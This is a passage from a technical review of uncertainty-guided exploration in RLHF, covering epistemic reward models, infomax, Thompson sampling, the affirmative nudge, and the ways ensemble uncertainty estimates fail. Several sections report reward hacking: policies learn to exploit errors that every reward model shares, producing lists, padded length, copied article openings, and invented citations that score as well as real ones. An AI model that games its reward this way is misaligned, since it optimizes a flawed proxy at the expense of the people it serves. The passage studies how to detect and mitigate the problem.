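At some points during training, both reward models predicted a probability below 0.5 for the first response and so ranked the two in the wrong order. However, the ENN's confidence interval, two standard deviations on either side of its prediction, always reached above 0.5. By 40,000 comparisons, the ENN's prediction had risen above 0.5, while the Boltzmann system's reward model still predicted a probability below 0.5.

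Both reward models had to learn the ranking from comparisons on a different set of prompts. Boltzmann exploration rarely selects responses that its reward model scores low, so a mistaken low score can persist. Double Thompson sampling keeps selecting such responses as long as at least one of its reward model's heads sometimes ranks them first.

This example illustrates how uncertainty estimates can help, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose a prompt on which the two systems had ended up with different responses. The difference between those responses was also small, since a preference of 57.5% corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.30.

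### Training the policy as choices arrive

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues reported results from a system that also trains the policy. They used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. Their 202,000 unique prompts came from an internal collection and covered writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics, science and other topics. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 to choose settings and the remaining 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback.

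They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Responses shown to the rater | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two samples from the original policy | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two samples from the latest policy | Every 25,600 choices, starting again from the initial parameters |
| Online RLHF | A random two of 16 samples from the current policy | After every 64 choices |
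| Information-directed exploration | The two of 16 samples with the highest variance in choice probability | After every 64 choices |

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 to match. Win rates were measured against the original Gemma model, before any RLHF.

The researchers illustrate the difference in quality with a multiple-choice problem about a person who would have gone 20 km further by walking at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h. The task is to find how far the person actually walked. The policy trained offline made an algebra mistake, got 33.33 km and answered that none of the options was right. The policy trained with information-directed exploration gave a shorter solution and the correct answer, 50 km.

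Information-directed exploration, unlike the 2024 design, doesn't save labels by generating more text. It samples 16 responses for each prompt that it sends to the rater and another 16 for a second prompt that it uses only to train the policy, for a total of 640,000 responses for 20,000 choices. Offline RLHF samples two responses per prompt when collecting choices and two more when training the policy, for a total of 800,000 responses for 200,000 choices.

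### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improve for a while and then collapse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can go back to a policy from before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate. In the team's experiments, both remedies gave lower win rates than an "affirmative nudge", a small change to the update rule.

The basic rule strengthens or weakens a response according to its predicted choice probability $p$ minus one half. The nudge adds a small positive constant $\epsilon$, so response $y$ contributes

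$$\left(p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

to the policy's update. The gradient is the direction in which the policy's parameters should move to make $y$ more likely. A separate term limits how far the policy moves from a running average of its own recent parameters.

The algorithm processes each pair in both orders, so the other response gets a weight of $\tfrac12 - p + \epsilon$. Asghari and colleagues don't state the size of $\epsilon$. Suppose it is 0.05. If $p=0.9$, the weights are $+0.45$ and $-0.35$, compared with $+0.40$ and $-0.40$ without $\epsilon$. If $p=0.5$, both weights are $+0.05$, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to produce either response.

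They don't explain why this prevents the collapse. Adding a constant would have no effect on average if the responses were random samples from the policy's full distribution. The policy can't make all its responses more likely at once, because their probabilities must add up to one, and the pushes cancel. But the candidate responses come from a restricted sampler, which picks each token from only the five that the policy considers most probable. If those five tokens have a total probability of $S$, the average effect of the nudge at that position is

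$$\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ln S,$$

which increases $S$.

This suggests a possible explanation. When training makes a poor response less likely, some of its probability can go to tokens outside the top five. The sampler never draws those tokens, so the reward model never scores them, and over many updates the policy could drift towards unevaluated text. The nudge would counteract this drift. However, the calculation applies only to responses sampled at random, not to those selected for their scores or variance. Asghari and colleagues report no experiment that tests the explanation.

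### What the uncertainty estimates contribute

The tenfold saving comes from several changes combined. Online RLHF already differs from offline RLHF by using fresh responses from the current policy, updating after each batch and adding the nudge. It also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas offline RLHF uses random pairs. The reward model matters too, since online updates without one improved only modestly on offline RLHF.

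Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration is a fairer test of the uncertainty estimates, because the two algorithms differ mainly in the reward model's head and how they choose which pair to show. An MLP head alone didn't improve the other algorithms, so most of the gap between these two should come from how they choose pairs.

Asghari and colleagues plot this gap but don't say how many choices online RLHF needs to match a given win rate. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review that covers the paper, says that online and periodic RLHF "help but do not close the gap". The selection rule therefore seems to help, but it accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Periodic RLHF is hard to judge at this scale because after 20,000 choices it hasn't had its first update.

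Even the gap between the two online algorithms might not come entirely from better labels, because the policy also trains on the pair that the rater saw. Infomax tends to pick responses that differ in meaning or form, and the policy may learn more from such a pair than from two near-copies, even if the reward model learned nothing from the label. A researcher could separate these effects by showing the rater the infomax pair while training the policy on a random pair.

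The Gemma experiment also doesn't include a selection rule that uses an ordinary reward model, such as Boltzmann exploration, or one that picks the two responses with the most different embeddings. The BERT and Gemini Nano experiments did include rules without epistemic uncertainty, so they give better evidence that epistemic uncertainty matters. The Gemma experiment shows that a system using it can work at a larger scale.

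Other groups would find the result hard to check. Asghari and colleagues don't report the size of the nudge, the learning rates, the strength of the penalty on policy changes, or how many times they ran each algorithm, and their prompts aren't public.

### Infomax in the two DeepMind experiments

Infomax fell behind double Thompson sampling in 2024 but worked well in 2026. The results are compatible because the 2026 experiment compared infomax only with random pairs, and Dwaracherla and colleagues also reported that active exploration beat passive exploration. Still, several features of the 2026 design probably suited infomax better.

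The 2026 version of infomax used more particles and chose from fewer pairs than the 2024 version, so it was less likely to pick a pair only because it had overestimated the variance. Suppose every pair had the same true variance and the estimates were independent, with normally distributed particles. The highest of the 2024 version's 4,950 estimates, each from ten particles, would be about 3.5 times the true variance, while the highest of the 2026 version's 120 estimates, each from a hundred particles, would be about 1.4 times. Pairs that share a response aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller.

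Double Thompson sampling needs only enough particles to include the plausible winners, because it doesn't involve finding an extreme value of a noisy estimate. This may be why ten particles were enough in the 2024 experiments.

The trainable backbone may also keep general information about rewards useful for longer, because its nine billion trainable parameters can keep learning new distinctions after the small heads of 2024 would have stopped. Training the 2026 policy on low-scoring responses also favours infomax. All these explanations are untested, and double Thompson sampling might have saved even more labels in the same system.

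### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that information-directed exploration with one million choices would match offline RLHF with one billion. They obtain this figure by fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and the fit determines $a$ and $b$. The win rate is 0.5 at $n=a$ and approaches 1 as $n$ grows, with a larger $b$ giving a faster approach.

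To find the saving, set the two win rates equal. If $n$ is the number of choices for the efficient algorithm, offline RLHF needs

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{eff}}}\right)^{b_{\text{eff}}/b_{\text{off}}}.$$

The ratio $n_{\text{off}}/n$ therefore grows as $n$ raised to the power $b_{\text{eff}}/b_{\text{off}} - 1$. A 10-fold saving at 20,000 choices and a 1,000-fold saving at one million imply that $b_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2.2 times $b_{\text{off}}$. If $b_{\text{eff}}$ were 1.9 times $b_{\text{off}}$, with the same saving at 20,000, the projected saving at one million would be about 340-fold. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would stay at 10-fold.

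One billion choices is 5,000 times the 200,000 available in the experiment, so a small error in the fitted exponents has a large effect. The curve also assumes that the win rate can approach 1. But some prompts probably leave no room for improvement, such as a request to label a comment as positive or negative when the baseline already answers correctly. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the predicted choice probability on them would be 0.5 and the overall win rate could not exceed 0.95.

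A ceiling on win rates could make the projection wrong in either direction. If offline RLHF levelled off at a lower win rate than the efficient algorithm, no number of offline choices would close the gap, and the ratio would have no finite value. If the efficient algorithm levelled off first, the saving would stop growing. The Weekly Salt similarly distinguishes the saving measured in the simulator, which it considers fairly solid, from the claim that the trend would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

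### Evidence from other groups

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined an epistemic reward model with Thompson sampling while updating the policy online. They tested their system, SEA, on a summarisation task with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and three methods of training the policy directly on comparisons. SEA reached higher win rates than online training with passively sampled responses. It also needed fewer comparisons than two other exploration methods, one that adds an optimism bonus to the policy's loss and one that selects pairs using rewards inferred from the policy.

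According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work of this kind, including SEA, reduced the amount of feedback needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts than they used. A model again supplied the preferences in the SEA experiments, so the result supports the DeepMind findings but does not show how the method would perform with people.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the method in the 2024 DeepMind experiments was poorly matched to the test. Double Thompson sampling suits a service whose users have to read both responses, because it tries to keep both good. But Dwaracherla and colleagues measured only the quality of the final system, as a developer with paid annotators would. Under that measure, a different rule might have saved more labels. Liu and colleagues report that pure exploration, which always picks the most uncertain pair, isn't the best choice either.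 They also point out that a fixed policy limits which responses the system can ever learn about.

Melikidze and colleagues got much less favourable results when they tested the two rules from the DeepMind experiments. They built a dataset with each selection rule, using their language-model judge and prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO and separately trained an ordinary reward model on it.

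The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the reward-model column gives the score on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as too small to be meaningful.

| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
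|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Fixed pair of a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs. Double Thompson sampling found strong responses, but it often compared two that were about equally good, which gave DPO little to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look for a large gap in quality, did far better. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they outperformed both random pairs and the dueling-bandit rules when those had 60,000. The paper therefore claims that as little as one sixth of the data can be enough.

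It isn't clear how much of that saving comes from uncertainty estimates. The Qwen rule always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's response is better. It uses no reward model or labels, yet it gave the best fine-tuned model. Its advantage didn't extend to reward-model training or to two alternatives to DPO, where DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best. The published comparison lacks a useful control, which would pair the responses with the highest and lowest average reward across the ensemble and ignore the ensemble's disagreement.

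The results differ from those of the DeepMind experiments partly because the systems use comparisons differently. In the 2024 design, a comparison only improves the reward model, which then picks the best of 100 responses. DPO trains the policy directly on the two responses, so a label on a close pair can be informative about rewards but barely improve the policy. Responses from thirty different models also differ much more in quality than repeated samples from one model.

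The reward model results are closer to a direct test, but they also differ from the 2024 findings. Infomax beat random pairs by 0.019, just under the threshold for a meaningful difference, and double Thompson sampling was clearly worse than random. Its implementation drew each response's reward separately, which discards the correlations that a shared epistemic index preserves. The benchmark also tests reward models on a broad range of responses, whereas the 2024 evaluation depended mainly on finding the best response from one model.

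Active selection saved less feedback when Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models than when they fine-tuned policies. The reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match models trained on the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of roughly a third.

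## Ways the uncertainty estimates go wrong

Active selection reduces the number of labels needed only if the particles disagree where the reward model is wrong. When they all agree on a wrong answer, the uncertainty estimate is low, so a rule such as infomax selects other examples for the rater to label.

### Errors that every particle shares

Suppose particle $k$'s error on a response is $s + u_k$, where $s$ is shared by every particle and $u_k$ is specific to particle $k$. The variance across particles depends only on the $u_k$, because subtracting the average score removes $s$. Adding particles doesn't reduce $s$. If $s$ and each $u_k$ are independent with variance 0.5, the average of five particles has an error variance of 0.6, and the average of a hundred still has 0.505. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit for panels of automated judges, where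 adding correlated judges provides less information than the number of votes suggests. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast averaging helps when the reward models are draws from one distribution, such as separate training runs. But the average can only approach the mean of that distribution, so a bias common to every run remains.

Heads on one backbone share an error wherever the embedding omits relevant information. For example, if the embedding doesn't encode whether a court case cited in a tax answer exists, each of the hundred heads gives a real citation and an invented one the same score.

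Particles can also share an error even when the embedding contains the relevant information. Suppose comparisons show that raters like somewhat longer answers, and a linear head's weight on length averages 0.5 across particles, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an answer that is 10 units longer than its rival, the average reward difference is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so nearly every particle gives the longer answer at least a 98% chance of being preferred. Raters might dislike an answer that long, but in every particle the reward keeps rising linearly with length.

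Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how similar reward models are when they start from the same pretrained network. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task data, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models of the largest size had similar accuracy, with an average of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

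When one reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its picks much lower than it did, while those from the same run tended to overrate them too. An ensemble of five therefore worked better when its members came from different pretraining runs. With the largest reward models on the Reddit task, the chosen summaries had a win rate of 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five runs.

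Pretraining the ensemble members separately didn't remove the errors they shared. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the five-run ensemble, roughly half the policy's responses were lists. On the Reddit task the summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so measuring their disagreement didn't reveal the problem.

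Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test an epistemic neural network, but they suggest that such networks may have the same flaw, because they don't explicitly account for how far an input is from the training data. Prior functions should help in principle, since the output of a random network with hidden layers can bend in either direction at unfamiliar lengths, but the bend has to be large enough. If the prior functions contribute a standard deviation of 1 to the reward difference in the length example, reversing the shared advantage of 5 takes a draw five standard deviations from the mean, which a hundred particles will almost never contain.

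Infomax can prolong an error that all the particles share. When every particle gives a list a 98% chance against ordinary prose, the variance is close to zero, so infomax doesn't select the pair and the rater never sees it. If half the policy's responses are lists, a random pair would match a list against prose half the time, and a few unexpected choices by raters would expose the mistake. A developer could send raters some random pairs alongside the selected ones, or use more varied particles. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads, although LoRA particles still start from one pretrained model.

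Disagreement between reward models can also be used to penalise uncertain rewards while training the policy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward, and using the lowest reward from five models. A larger reward model provided the preference labels, 25% of which were flipped in some runs. Both penalties stopped the true reward from falling in best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses. In reinforcement learning they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original policy, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. Eisenstein and colleagues got less favourable results with human comparisons, where a plain average usually did about as well as the more conservative rules. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces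 the computation needed for the lowest-reward rule by putting linear heads on a shared encoder, but the heads then share more errors, and a penalty based on disagreement cannot correct errors on which the models agree.

### Responses that move away from the data

As the policy improves, it writes responses unlike the ones raters have judged. Disagreement among reward models should then rise, and it partly does. Coste and colleagues found that, without added label noise, the variance across five reward models nearly tripled while the policy trained on their average reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses less consistently as reinforcement learning went on, particularly when the models came from different pretraining runs.

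The most direct test of an ENN under distributional shift uses images. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) took epinets that earlier work had trained on ImageNet and ran them on three collections of altered or unfamiliar images. They compared the epinets with the same ResNets without an epinet and with ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s.

| Test images | Result with an epinet |
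|---|---|
| ImageNet-A: photographs selected because they fool a ResNet-50 | Accuracy below 10%, similar to the ResNet alone |
| ImageNet-O: objects from none of the 1,000 training classes | Not much better than random guessing at telling them from ordinary test images |
| ImageNet-C: test images with 16 types of corruption at five strengths | About as many errors as the ResNet alone |

On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the epinets had far lower joint log loss than the ResNets or the ensembles. Confidence was also reasonable on both datasets. On ImageNet-A, each model gave its chosen class an average probability of only 34% to 42%, and on ImageNet-C confidence fell as the corruption got worse.

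The results on ImageNet-O were much worse. The plain ResNets and the ensembles made more confident predictions for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones, and the epinets hardly distinguished the two. Lu and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the predictions over $z$, so they didn't test disagreement between particles as a warning signal. But a very confident average limits how much the particles can disagree. If a class has an average probability of 0.9, the variance of that probability across particles is at most 0.09, compared with 0.25 when the average is 0.5.

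A reward model can face either kind of change. Gradual drift in style is closer to the corrupted images, while a response that exploits the reward model may be closer to an image of an object outside the training classes. The image results don't show how often either change happens with text. Lu and colleagues evaluated existing networks without retraining any, so their results don't measure variation between training runs. They didn't design the epinet for changed inputs, and they suggest giving it a stronger prior, for example by training on altered copies of the data.

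A fix chosen on familiar data can make models worse on other data. Making predictions more extreme helped on ordinary ImageNet images, but it made every model tested worse on ImageNet-A and made the ResNets and epinets worse on ImageNet-C. A developer who tunes the scale of a reward model's outputs on old comparisons could have the same problem after the policy changes.

Collecting comparisons from the current policy is the more practical solution. Asghari and colleagues do this after every 64 choices, so raters soon judge each new kind of response, provided the selection rule shows it to them. An offline reward model doesn't get this correction.

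### When selection does no better than chance

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active selection on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and found no benefit. Each member of their ensemble was a copy of the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters, with its own randomly initialised last layer. They fine-tuned every weight of each copy, with a bootstrap. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and revealed the human choice for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 choices.

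Over five random seeds, none of three rules for selecting comparisons was significantly more accurate than random selection, either on Reddit posts or on news articles. One rule chose the comparison with the least confident prediction, and another chose the one with the highest variance in choice probability. The third, a form of Thompson sampling, chose the comparison that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

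The failure could have come from the selection rules or the uncertainty estimates, so Gleave and Irving checked the estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated it as an oracle, which gave them the correct choice probability for every pair. They then trained ensembles on choices sampled from the oracle and compared each ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's variance accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. Yet the original models' average predictions were well calibrated.

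Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They also found that the noise in human choices varied greatly between pairs and was often much larger than the epistemic uncertainty, which would explain why choosing the least confident prediction didn't help. The bootstrap raised the correlation slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. This weakens the earlier case for adding a bootstrap to reward models, although these ensembles had no prior functions to combine it with.

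Later experiments that found gains differed from Gleave and Irving's in several ways at once. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) chose from 4,950 possible pairs of new responses per prompt, while Gleave and Irving chose from 16 existing pairs, which they warned might understate the benefit. Dwaracherla and colleagues also measured the quality of the best response out of 100 instead of accuracy on all pairs. They trained each head with a pull towards a different set of starting weights and used a simulator as the rater. No published experiment changes these features one at a time.

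Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, kept more of the original setting, using the same human comparisons and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen seven-billion-parameter model. Choosing comparisons by information gain alone again did no better than random selection on the Reddit data, even with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters. When they also favoured unfamiliar prompts, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection, and 68% fewer on news articles, which it hadn't trained on. Removing either criterion made the results worse, so the uncertainty estimates did contain useful information.

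*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection when a policy trains by DPO on its own fresh responses. It suggests that modern language models already contain much of the information the labels would add, and that a random sample of their responses is varied enough. It tested only one strategy, which picks prompts by entropy and then filters pairs by the gap in reward. That strategy doesn't use disagreement between particles, so the result raises doubts about active selection in general more than it tests ENNs.

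### Repeated, odd and skewed queries

Melo and colleagues traced the failure of plain information gain to repeated prompts. Their pool had about 14,000 distinct prompts, each with several pairs of summaries. The program scored every pair and filled a whole batch before retraining, so a batch could include several pairs from one uncertain prompt, even though the first label might have provided most of the information to be gained from the others. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

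Their remedy adds a second term to the information gain $\hat U$ of each pair:

$$\hat U(x,y,y') + \beta\left[\ln D(x) - \frac{\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)}{d}\right].$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to one of its near neighbours, so it is larger for unusual prompts. The term $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts within that neighbourhood, $d$ is the length of the embedding, and $\psi$ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. Choosing one prompt raises $n$ for the prompts around it and immediately lowers their scores, without retraining. For most of training, batches then contained no repeated prompts.

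Repetition probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's result, because drawing 16 random comparisons for each choice limits repetition. The 2026 DeepMind system never repeats a prompt, so only the overlap between related prompts, described earlier, remains.

Melo and colleagues note that a method that favours unusual prompts can give nonsensical ones high scores if their embeddings are scattered. They connect this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent that seeks novelty gets stuck watching random static.

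Variance across particles can similarly favour odd responses, as when infomax picked the two poor responses in the four-particle example. If a response switches language halfway through, its scores may vary widely because raters have judged few like it. A label would reduce that uncertainty but would help little if the policy almost never produces such responses. Asghari and colleagues sample from the top five tokens, which should exclude most garbled text before pairs are selected, but they don't report how many of the selected pairs were odd or useless.

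Reusing selected data can also make a reward model less accurate. Choosing pairs by their text doesn't bias the labels, since raters judge a given pair the same way however it was chosen. A reward model flexible enough to fit every pair should therefore eventually reach the same predictions however the pairs were chosen. But a small head can't fit every pair, so it will fit best where the labels are concentrated. This may be one reason double Thompson sampling gave Melikidze and colleagues a worse reward model than random pairs did. They also warn that their pipeline may amplify biases in prompts, annotators or judges, and recommend monitoring for changes in the data.

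Reweighting the data afterwards can't fully fix this, because infomax never selects some kinds of pair. Reserving a tenth of the labels for random pairs would be safer. With 20,000 choices, that would leave 2,000 for testing, enough to measure the reward model's accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point. The same pairs could reveal errors that the particles share.

### Raters who keep disagreeing

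With a single reward function, the Bradley–Terry model treats even consistent differences between raters as chance. If 60% of users always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one, the particles eventually converge on a 0.6 probability that the short answer is preferred. The epistemic uncertainty is then close to zero, although the developer still doesn't know which answer a given user wants. A policy that maximises the reward always writes the short answer and satisfies 60% of users, while one that received each user's preference as input could satisfy everyone.

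The particles can also converge on the wrong probabilities. If three equal groups of raters rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single reward function can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so every particle's prediction approaches 0.5 when the true probability is 0.67. More data narrows the spread of predictions around 0.5 without correcting the error.

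A model can also underestimate its uncertainty when each rater supplies many comparisons. Suppose 100 choices between short and long answers come from five raters, who each make 20 choices and never change their preference. A model that treats the choices as independent will estimate the share who prefer short answers with a standard error of about 0.05. But there are only five independent observations, so the standard error should be about 0.22. A developer using a bootstrap can correct for this by keeping or dropping all of a rater's choices together for each particle.

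None of these problems could appear in the DeepMind experiments, because one reward model generates every simulated choice, so there are no groups with different tastes, no cycles and no raters with lasting habits. The ENN's assumption of a single reward function is true by construction, and the same simulator then measures the win rate. Coste and colleagues added disagreement by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, but this spreads the noise evenly over all pairs, while real disagreement is much greater on some pairs than on others. The two experiments on human comparisons of summaries saved fewer labels than the DeepMind ones. Gleave and Irving found no saving, and Melo and colleagues needed a third fewer labels on Reddit posts. Both experiments used fixed pools of comparisons, which may account for some of the difference.

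Human raters can also agree for a bad reason. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copies because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. An ENN trained on such labels would give copied summaries a high reward with low uncertainty, so no selection rule based on its uncertainty would detect the problem. Clearer instructions and more time per comparison address the cause.

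Some methods estimate disagreement between raters separately from the model's own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* lists several reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each reward, with the variance representing aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) penalises uncertain rewards using one weight for the model's own uncertainty and another for disagreement among three simulated annotators. These estimates can show that a question is divisive, but they don't predict which user prefers which answer.

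If the reward model takes information about the rater as an extra input, some of the disagreement that looked aleatoric becomes epistemic, because further comparisons can show what a particular group of raters prefers. The particles' predictions could differ for one group and agree for another, and the developer could use that difference to choose which rater to ask as well as which pair to show.
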